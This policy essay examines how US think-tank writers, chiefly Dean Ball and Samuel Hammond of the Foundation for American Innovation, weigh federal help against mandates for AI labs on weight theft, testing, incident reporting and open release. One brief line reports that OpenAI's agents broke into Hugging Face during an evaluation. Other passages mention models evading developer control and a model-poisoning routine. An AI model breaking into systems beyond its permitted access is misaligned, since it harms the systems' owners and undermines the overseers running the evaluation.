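
### How help becomes leverage

The same worry applies to the protections the tech right has asked for. Each gives officials some knowledge of a lab or something they can take away from it.

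| Help | What the government gains | How it could use this in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearances | Personal histories of key staff, and the power to suspend a clearance | Shut an executive out of briefings and classified contracts |
| Classified warnings | Control over what the lab may repeat | Press the lab to act for reasons it cannot explain to customers |
| Test attacks | A list of weaknesses the lab has not fixed | Cite them as grounds for a restriction |
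| Government-owned secure sites | Control of the building | Decide who may run which model there |
| Tests before release | Early knowledge of what a model can do | Ask for a delay, or for a say in who gets access |

A lab whose largest model runs in a federal building and whose security team relies on classified warnings has a lot to lose from a quarrel with the government, so it will hesitate to refuse an official's request even if no one threatens it.

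The Defense Production Act can also be used both for and against the labs. Tim Fist wanted the government to use the Act's priority orders to get turbines to AI companies sooner. Ball concedes that the same authority could in principle let the government commandeer a lab's computing power. He doubts it will, because the state and the labs depend on each other, and because every bank, university and industry that uses AI has an interest in keeping it out of government control. This protects a lab with millions of ordinary customers more than one that works mainly in secure facilities for the Pentagon.

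The Fable episode supports only part of this argument. Officials reportedly noticed SK Telecom while checking the organisations that Anthropic had added to its access list, which a less cooperative company might not have shared. By the end of the dispute, Anthropic had also promised the government more access than before. But turning down federal protection would not have kept Fable online. The warning came from Amazon, and Lutnick used export law, which applies equally to a lab that has never held a clearance.

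### The case for letting officials in

Officials need to inspect the labs' models and networks to protect them. The NSA has to know what a model can do to judge whether China will make it a top-priority target. A federal team cannot find the holes in a lab's network unless the lab lets it look for them. Some secrecy is also reasonable, because detailed public tests of hacking ability could show attackers what to practise.

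Deciding what officials may do with what they learn is harder. Stamos compares AI labs with Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration has staff inside Boeing's factories and can ground its planes, but Boeing knows the rules, the reason for a grounding and the repair that will end it. He says Anthropic had no written standard to meet. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

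The review under Executive Order 14409 is also poorly suited to stopping theft. The NSA's benchmarks measure how well a model hacks, but to find out whether a spy could copy its weights, inspectors would need to examine the lab's servers, access logs and staff vetting. A lab could therefore complete the 30-day review with its weights badly guarded.

Congress could allow inspections of the labs while limiting how the government uses the findings. Its 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats restricts how regulators may use what companies report. A similar rule for labs would let a federal team point out a weak login system without giving another agency grounds to block a release. Officials might still want a model taken offline if a flaw were serious enough, and Congress would have to write a standard for those cases, which Anthropic lacked in June.

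## Why theft counts as the state's job and other mandates are resisted

FAI's writers explain in pieces, mostly in essays about particular bills, why the government should protect AI labs from foreign spies but impose few duties on them for anything else. Joined together, with some gaps filled from their allies, the pieces make this argument:

| Step | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|
| Defence against foreign states is a public good, so companies buy too little of it | Tim Fist states that labs underinvest in security; the link to national defence is inferred |
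| Only the government has the intelligence on foreign spies and the power to retaliate | Leopold Aschenbrenner and David Feith state the part about intelligence; the rest is inferred |
| A theft harms the nation more than the lab | Sella Nevo states this for sabotage; for theft it is mostly inferred |
| So protecting labs from foreign spies is the state's job | Stated by several allies |
| The threat of theft is understood well enough to act on | Inferred |
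| Rules for other AI risks would write guesses into law | Stated by Dean Ball |
| Such rules would slow the United States in its race with China | Stated by Ball and Samuel Hammond |
| So the state should help against theft and impose few other duties | Inferred |

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded. A warning about Chinese hackers comes close, since ten labs can use it as easily as one. A guard at a lab's door is not a public good because he protects only that lab, but the public still has a stake in him because a theft would also harm people outside the company.

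That kind of harm gives the government a reason to step in, but it does not settle whether officials should help the company or give it orders. They do both with bank robbery. The FBI investigates, and federal law has required banks to install security devices since 1968. The case for federal help is therefore compatible with imposing duties on the labs. To resist those duties, FAI's writers also have to show that such requirements would do more harm than good.

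### What Ball disliked in California's bill

In February 2024 Ball, then at the Hoover Institution, attacked the first version of California's SB 1047 in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in Hyperdimensional. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out any "hazardous capability", such as making it much easier to do $500 million of damage by hacking critical infrastructure. A developer that couldn't certify this would have had further duties, the first of which was to protect the model from theft, including by "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled and patient hackers, who often work for a state.

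Ball listed that duty among the bill's burdens but objected to other requirements. Models often have abilities that nobody predicted before training, and their misuse also depends on other people. Ball posed as the IT director of a wastewater plant, as a hacker might, and got GPT-4 to write an email telling staff to reset their passwords. He argued that a developer can no more rule out such uses than Apple can guarantee what people will do with a MacBook. He thought the bill would probably end American leadership in AI if it covered every model distributed in California.

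Two months later, in Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), he mocked the idea of model weights that "escape" from data centres as "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law", but he did not discuss spies stealing them.

His main objection, that a developer cannot know what a stranger will do with a model, does not apply well to theft. A developer can know who is able to copy the weights, whether those people log in securely and whether anyone checks the records. This is a good reason to treat theft differently from misuse, but it also makes a binding rule on theft easier to write and for an inspector to check.

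California's legislators later loosened the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that developers would have decided the details of their own safety plans, including measures against model theft. They would have had to publish a redacted version of the plan and undergo a yearly outside audit.

### What Ball proposed instead

In October 2025 Ball published his own bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which borrows part of this approach. It would require any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research in the previous three years to publish a "safety and security framework" explaining how it tests for dangerous abilities, when it would stop training a model, and how it secures "unreleased model weights". Theft of those weights counts as a "critical safety incident", and the company would have to state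 in advance whom it would notify of one and how quickly. The Federal Trade Commission could seek penalties against a company that failed to publish its framework.

Ball's draft sets no minimum level of security, so a lab with weak security could comply by describing it. The draft does cover the danger that a model might evade its developer's control, which is similar to what Ball had called science fiction the year before.

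Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* argues that there is enough evidence that frontier models can help people hack or misuse biology to justify "modest policy action". But because nobody knows how or when the harm will come, it argues that detailed government rules on preventing it are "likely to cause more problems than they solve". It favors requiring the labs to choose their own precautions and disclose them publicly, and leaving the courts to award damages for harm already done.

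Ball also told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", although he thinks superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years. A reactive government can act against distillation, which the labs have already documented, but would struggle to justify spending tens of billions of dollars on buildings meant to stop a theft of weights that nobody has publicly confirmed.

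Disclosure also works less well for security than for most other risks. A lab can publish its tests for bioweapons knowledge without making the weapons much easier to build, but a full account of its defences would help thieves. Ball therefore lets companies move sensitive details into a confidential annex and keep an unredacted copy for five years. The public would learn less about precautions against spies than about any others, and officials might learn no more than the public, because he doesn't require companies to send the unredacted copy to any agency.

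In this draft, Ball treats stolen weights much like the other dangers, requiring disclosure and leaving the precautions to the company. Theft is different mainly because officials can act against it themselves, such as by warning a lab or pursuing a spy.

Some opponents of regulation think even this approach leads to too much government. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, a reply on the law and economics blog *Truth on the Market*, Stout (2026) points out that the independent verifiers Ball favours would need licences, access to the labs' private systems and the power to compel disclosure. The labs would also pay the organisations that judge them, as debt issuers pay credit-rating agencies. Stout prefers narrow rules against particular misuses, and perhaps identity checks on customers who want the most dangerous capabilities.

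The Foundation for American Innovation credits Ball's proposal as the model for the structure of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office lists frontier AI frameworks, critical safety incidents and independent verification organisations among the bill's defined terms. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the bill would put mandates on large frontier developers and stop states from regulating model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks that as written it would do more harm than good because of the ban on state laws.

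### Testing, but not handing over the weights

Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages, is much closer to what FAI's writers fear. It would put a "duty of care" on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. It would also have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced models. A developer would have to give the department its code, training data and model weights on request, and could not deploy the model if it refused.

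Hammond and Blaine Dillingham, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, attacked the draft in the foundation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). They object to the handover partly because sending weights to the government "merely opens up additional vectors for attack". They count 159 successful intrusions at the Energy Department between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into the department's business networks in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons.

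This is a sound argument against copying weights to another target. It is also a problem for anyone who wants the labs' most valuable models kept in government buildings. Hammond wanted this in 2023 and named the Energy Department as a possible overseer. It is a much weaker argument against federal warnings or test attacks, since both leave the weights with the lab.

Dillingham and Hammond also write that labs have "an inherent incentive" to protect their property, but concede that even the labs sometimes fall short. Fist's case for federal help depends on this incentive being too weak, since labs would need less help if it were enough. But if it is too weak, the objection to a binding security rule is less convincing.

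They welcome the bill's permanent legal basis for CAISI and its requirement that foreign AI developers appoint an American agent who can receive lawsuits. But they want testing to remain voluntary, and say the creation of CAISI settled that question. It settled the administration's policy at the time, but Congress can still decide otherwise.

Ball takes the same position on testing. His April 2026 *Economist* article, *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), opens with the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. A few weeks later, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) set out a voluntary test. Labs would show CAISI any model with significant new abilities two or three weeks before general release. If the model could endanger critical systems, the cybersecurity agency CISA could draw on an existing fund to help likely victims prepare.

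Ball and Frazier doubt that the president could make such tests compulsory. They think Congress meant the information-gathering powers in the Defense Production Act for finding weak points in supply chains. Hammond reads the same law more generously. In *Ninety-five theses on AI*, he calls using it to require disclosures from frontier labs "appropriate", even for people who doubt that very powerful AI is near, because it preserves the government's options under uncertainty. In the Foundation for American Innovation's copy of the list, he also calls safety tests and disclosures for the biggest labs "light-touch", provided they are temporary. Ball, by contrast, sees uncertainty as a reason to hold back from rules.

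### A mandate they support

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) published an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, on 4 June 2026. Its signatories want Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check each order for dangerous sequences, verify the customer and keep records, so that investigators can trace an attack to its source. Makers of DNA synthesis machines would have similar duties. Ball signed the letter, as did FAI's chief executive, Zach Graves, and its senior fellow Josh Wentzel.

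They call screening "one of the best understood and least disruptive biosecurity measures available". DNA companies formed a consortium to develop safeguards in 2009, and many of the largest already screen and record their orders. Wentzel told Fortune (2026) that a mandate was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial", and that the industry had asked for one. The letter even encourages states to consider their own requirements, provided these follow existing federal and industry guidelines.

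The signatories also admit that the evidence about AI and present-day biological threats is "genuinely mixed". They support the mandate anyway, because screening is cheap and works whether or not AI has made the threat worse. So when FAI's writers accept a mandate, they look for a clear and affordable precaution rather than certainty about the danger.

That test is more useful than asking whether the threat is well understood, since it is far from obvious that the threat of weight theft is. Lohn lists several reasons for Beijing to be wary of what it steals, including an April 2026 leak of Anthropic's code that exposed a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. But several precautions against theft, such as multifactor login, access logs and limits on who can copy a file, are as familiar as DNA screening and routine in many industries.

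### The same reasons applied to five measures

In all five cases below, much of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so this does not distinguish theft from the others. The cases differ in what the government can add, how clear the precaution is, and how much it would burden the labs.

| Measure | What government can add | Is it clear what to require? | Cost to American labs | Position of FAI's writers | Where the reasons point |
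|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards for weights | Knowledge of foreign attackers | Yes for basic controls, no for SL5 | Modest for basic controls, very high for SL5 | Ball: publish your measures, with no set standard | A mandate for the basics, federal help above that |
| Incident reporting | Links between attacks on different victims | Yes | Low | Hammond: compulsory; Ball: each lab publishes its own commitments | A mandate |
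| Pre-release testing | Secret knowledge about weapons and hacking | Partly; tests exist, but no agreed pass mark | Two or three weeks per model under Ball and Frazier's plan | Ball, Dillingham and Hammond: voluntary | Compulsory access for testers at most |
| DNA-order screening | A uniform rule and enforcement | Yes | Almost none; DNA companies pay | Ball, Graves and Wentzel: mandatory | A mandate |
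| Licensing | Power to stop a release | No | High | Ball, Dillingham and Hammond: opposed | No mandate yet |

Of the mandates the tech right resists, licensing differs most clearly from protection against theft. To license a model, officials would need to decide which abilities are too dangerous and how much risk is acceptable, and a wrong answer could keep a useful model off the market. Basic protection of weights requires no comparable judgment about what a model might do. The White House has wavered on licensing. *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (Bailey, 2026) recounts how it retreated from an "FDA for AI" within 48 hours of floating the idea in May 2026.

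Whether to mandate testing is harder to decide. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, argues that labs "can walk away at any time" under a voluntary scheme, and that the government should block any model that fails. It also says CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for reliable, systematic testing. That is a reason to fund more testers before making every lab wait for them. Congress could also require labs to let testers in without giving anyone a veto, which would avoid most of the guesswork Ball objects to.

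Incident reporting meets every test that FAI's writers apply to DNA screening. A lab can report that someone copied its files without having a theory of future AI, and its rivals can use the warning. The same reasoning applies to incidents other than foreign theft, such as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. A rule about spies would not have covered that break-in. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events and that even Europe's reporting requirement has important gaps.

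For model weights, these reasons support requiring labs to meet the lower security levels and helping them reach the higher ones. RAND has already specified the controls for SL3, but nobody has yet built SL5, so a law requiring SL5 now would be the kind of premature rule Ball warns about. A law requiring ordinary controls would not be premature, and it would remove the disadvantage a careful lab faces when its rivals spend less on security.

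### Two cases for binding rules

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, starts from the same belief as the tech right, that a company cannot be expected to hold off a determined state. He concludes that Washington has to command as well as help. Arnold is a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University who has written books about the harms of government secrecy, which makes his proposal more striking. He would sort AI models into three groups:

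- Low-risk models would stay unregulated, apart from minimal disclosure.
- Developers of intermediate models would have to publish information and carry out safety evaluations. The state would enforce secrecy for sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms.
- High-risk models would need secure data centres that the government audits, and staff with federal clearances and continuing security training. A new classification system would treat the models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets.

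Arnold was writing two weeks after the AI Action Plan, and he considers its light touch inadequate. He also argues that compulsory transparency, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed and Ball later adopted in his draft, is not enough, because publishing a safety plan cannot keep out Chinese intelligence. He is right about that, especially since the plans would leave out the most sensitive security details.

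Arnold's way of sorting the models is weaker because it depends on factors such as "strategic planning capabilities" and whether a model preserves its goals under pressure. Researchers still disagree about how to measure these, so a company could not be sure which group its next model belonged to. Making whole fields of research secret would also shut out most foreign researchers and end open publication. Arnold wants the government to treat the expense as a shared investment, but that would not make up for the loss of researchers.

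Jack Crovitz asks for less. He works at Palantir and edits a journal for the Palantir Foundation, so his demand for rules comes from inside the defence technology industry. *China is using American AI against the U.S* (Crovitz, 2025), an opinion article first published in The Washington Post on 29 December, begins with cases of misuse in which a Chinese security agent asked ChatGPT to plan a system for tracking Uyghurs and Chinese state hackers used Claude to attack companies and government agencies.

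Crovitz first wants Washington to require labs to ban such uses and report attempts at them. If the bans work, he argues, hostile governments will try to steal the models instead, so labs also need better defences. He leaves open whether Congress should require these defences by law, agencies should make them a condition of their contracts, or officials should press for them informally.

He is firmer about reporting. He calls mandatory reports of serious misuse and cyber incidents the "first security regulation" policymakers should pursue, and suggests copying the Pentagon's rules for its contractors. He says the cost of complying would be minimal but gives no figure. That is plausible for confirmed break-ins but less so for attempted misuse, because a lab with millions of users might have to review many suspicious conversations.

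Crovitz claims that industry leaders already support federal security standards, and quotes OpenAI's March 2025 submission. But OpenAI's suggestion concerned data centres abroad, so it is poor evidence that the company wanted a binding standard in the United States.

### Do the labs get help without duties?

A less flattering explanation for the tech right's position is that it suits the labs. They would get intelligence, faster clearances, cheaper power and sanctions on Chinese companies that copy their models, and would owe little in return.

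Ball's move to OpenAI, FAI's work with Anthropic and its legal project against "government overreach" make this worth considering. Some of the writers' arguments also appeal to the labs' interests. Ball and Frazier tell the labs that a voluntary testing scheme is "the one most likely to keep a mandatory one off the table". In *Be It Enacted*, Ball presents the duty to publish as a modest concession in return for three years without certain kinds of state law.

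Ball was attacking SB 1047 in early 2024, more than two years before he joined OpenAI, so the job cannot have produced his views, though the company may well have hired him because it liked them. His draft also counts against this explanation, because it would put duties on the labs that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce, although he notes that most frontier developers already write the documents it would require.

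FAI's support for DNA screening is weaker evidence of its independence from the AI labs than it looks. The duty to screen falls on DNA companies, and the labs benefit if those companies stop a customer whom the labs' own filters missed. Hammond and Daniel King's support for the MATCH Act is also weaker evidence, for similar reasons. The act's costs would fall mainly on companies that sell hardware to China, and Anthropic wants strict export controls.

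Hammond's support for compulsory disclosure is harder to explain as a favour to the labs, since OpenAI had asked for a "purely voluntary" arrangement. He has supported compulsory disclosure through several changes in policy.

The labs' interest best explains why Ball's draft goes no further than disclosure and sets no binding minimum for the security of weights. Such a minimum would protect the country and meet the test that FAI's writers apply to DNA screening. Ball's distrust of regulators would also explain the omission, and he had shown plenty of it before he had any connection with OpenAI. The ties are a good reason to check the arguments carefully, but they don't show that the labs dictated them.

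### Guarding weights and giving them away

Anyone who wants federal agents to keep model weights from China has to explain why a company should be free to post weights online, where Chinese labs can download them. In his first essay on SB 1047, Ball assumed that open-source AI benefits both innovation and safety. One of his main complaints was that the bill would make it nearly impossible to release a frontier model openly.

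One reason is that theft takes away the owner's choice of what to release. A company can publish an old model and keep its newest one private, whereas a thief takes the newest. Ball's 2025 draft accordingly asks for protection only of "unreleased" weights and treats open release as one "distribution mode" among several, alongside running a model on the company's own servers. He should have defined "unreleased" more carefully, because readers could take it to exclude a model such as Claude, which is sold to the public although its weights are secret.

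But the owner's consent makes no difference to what China can do with the weights. If the government should guard a model because the weights would strengthen a rival, that is also a reason to stop the owner from publishing them. Policymakers may also have no way to fix a mistake once an open model is out, according to an essay in Lawfare.

A better reply is that the timing of publication matters. Chinese labs trail by about seven months on average, so an American lab that publishes its model on the first day gives away that whole lead. If it waits until a year after the model was the best in the world, Chinese labs will typically have matched it five months earlier and will gain little. The gap varies by ability, so a model that is unusually good at hacking might need to stay private for longer. A lab can also publish weights while keeping its training methods secret, and those methods would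 still need protection from spies.

This allows a country to guard its newest models and still support open ones, but only within limits. Foreign customers will choose an American open model over a free Chinese one mainly if it is better, and Chinese labs can learn from any model better than their own. The United States can limit how much they learn by publishing models only slightly ahead of China's. If a model is far ahead of China's, the reasons for protecting it from spies are also reasons for restricting its open release, and Ball would have to accept a kind of rule that he fought in California.
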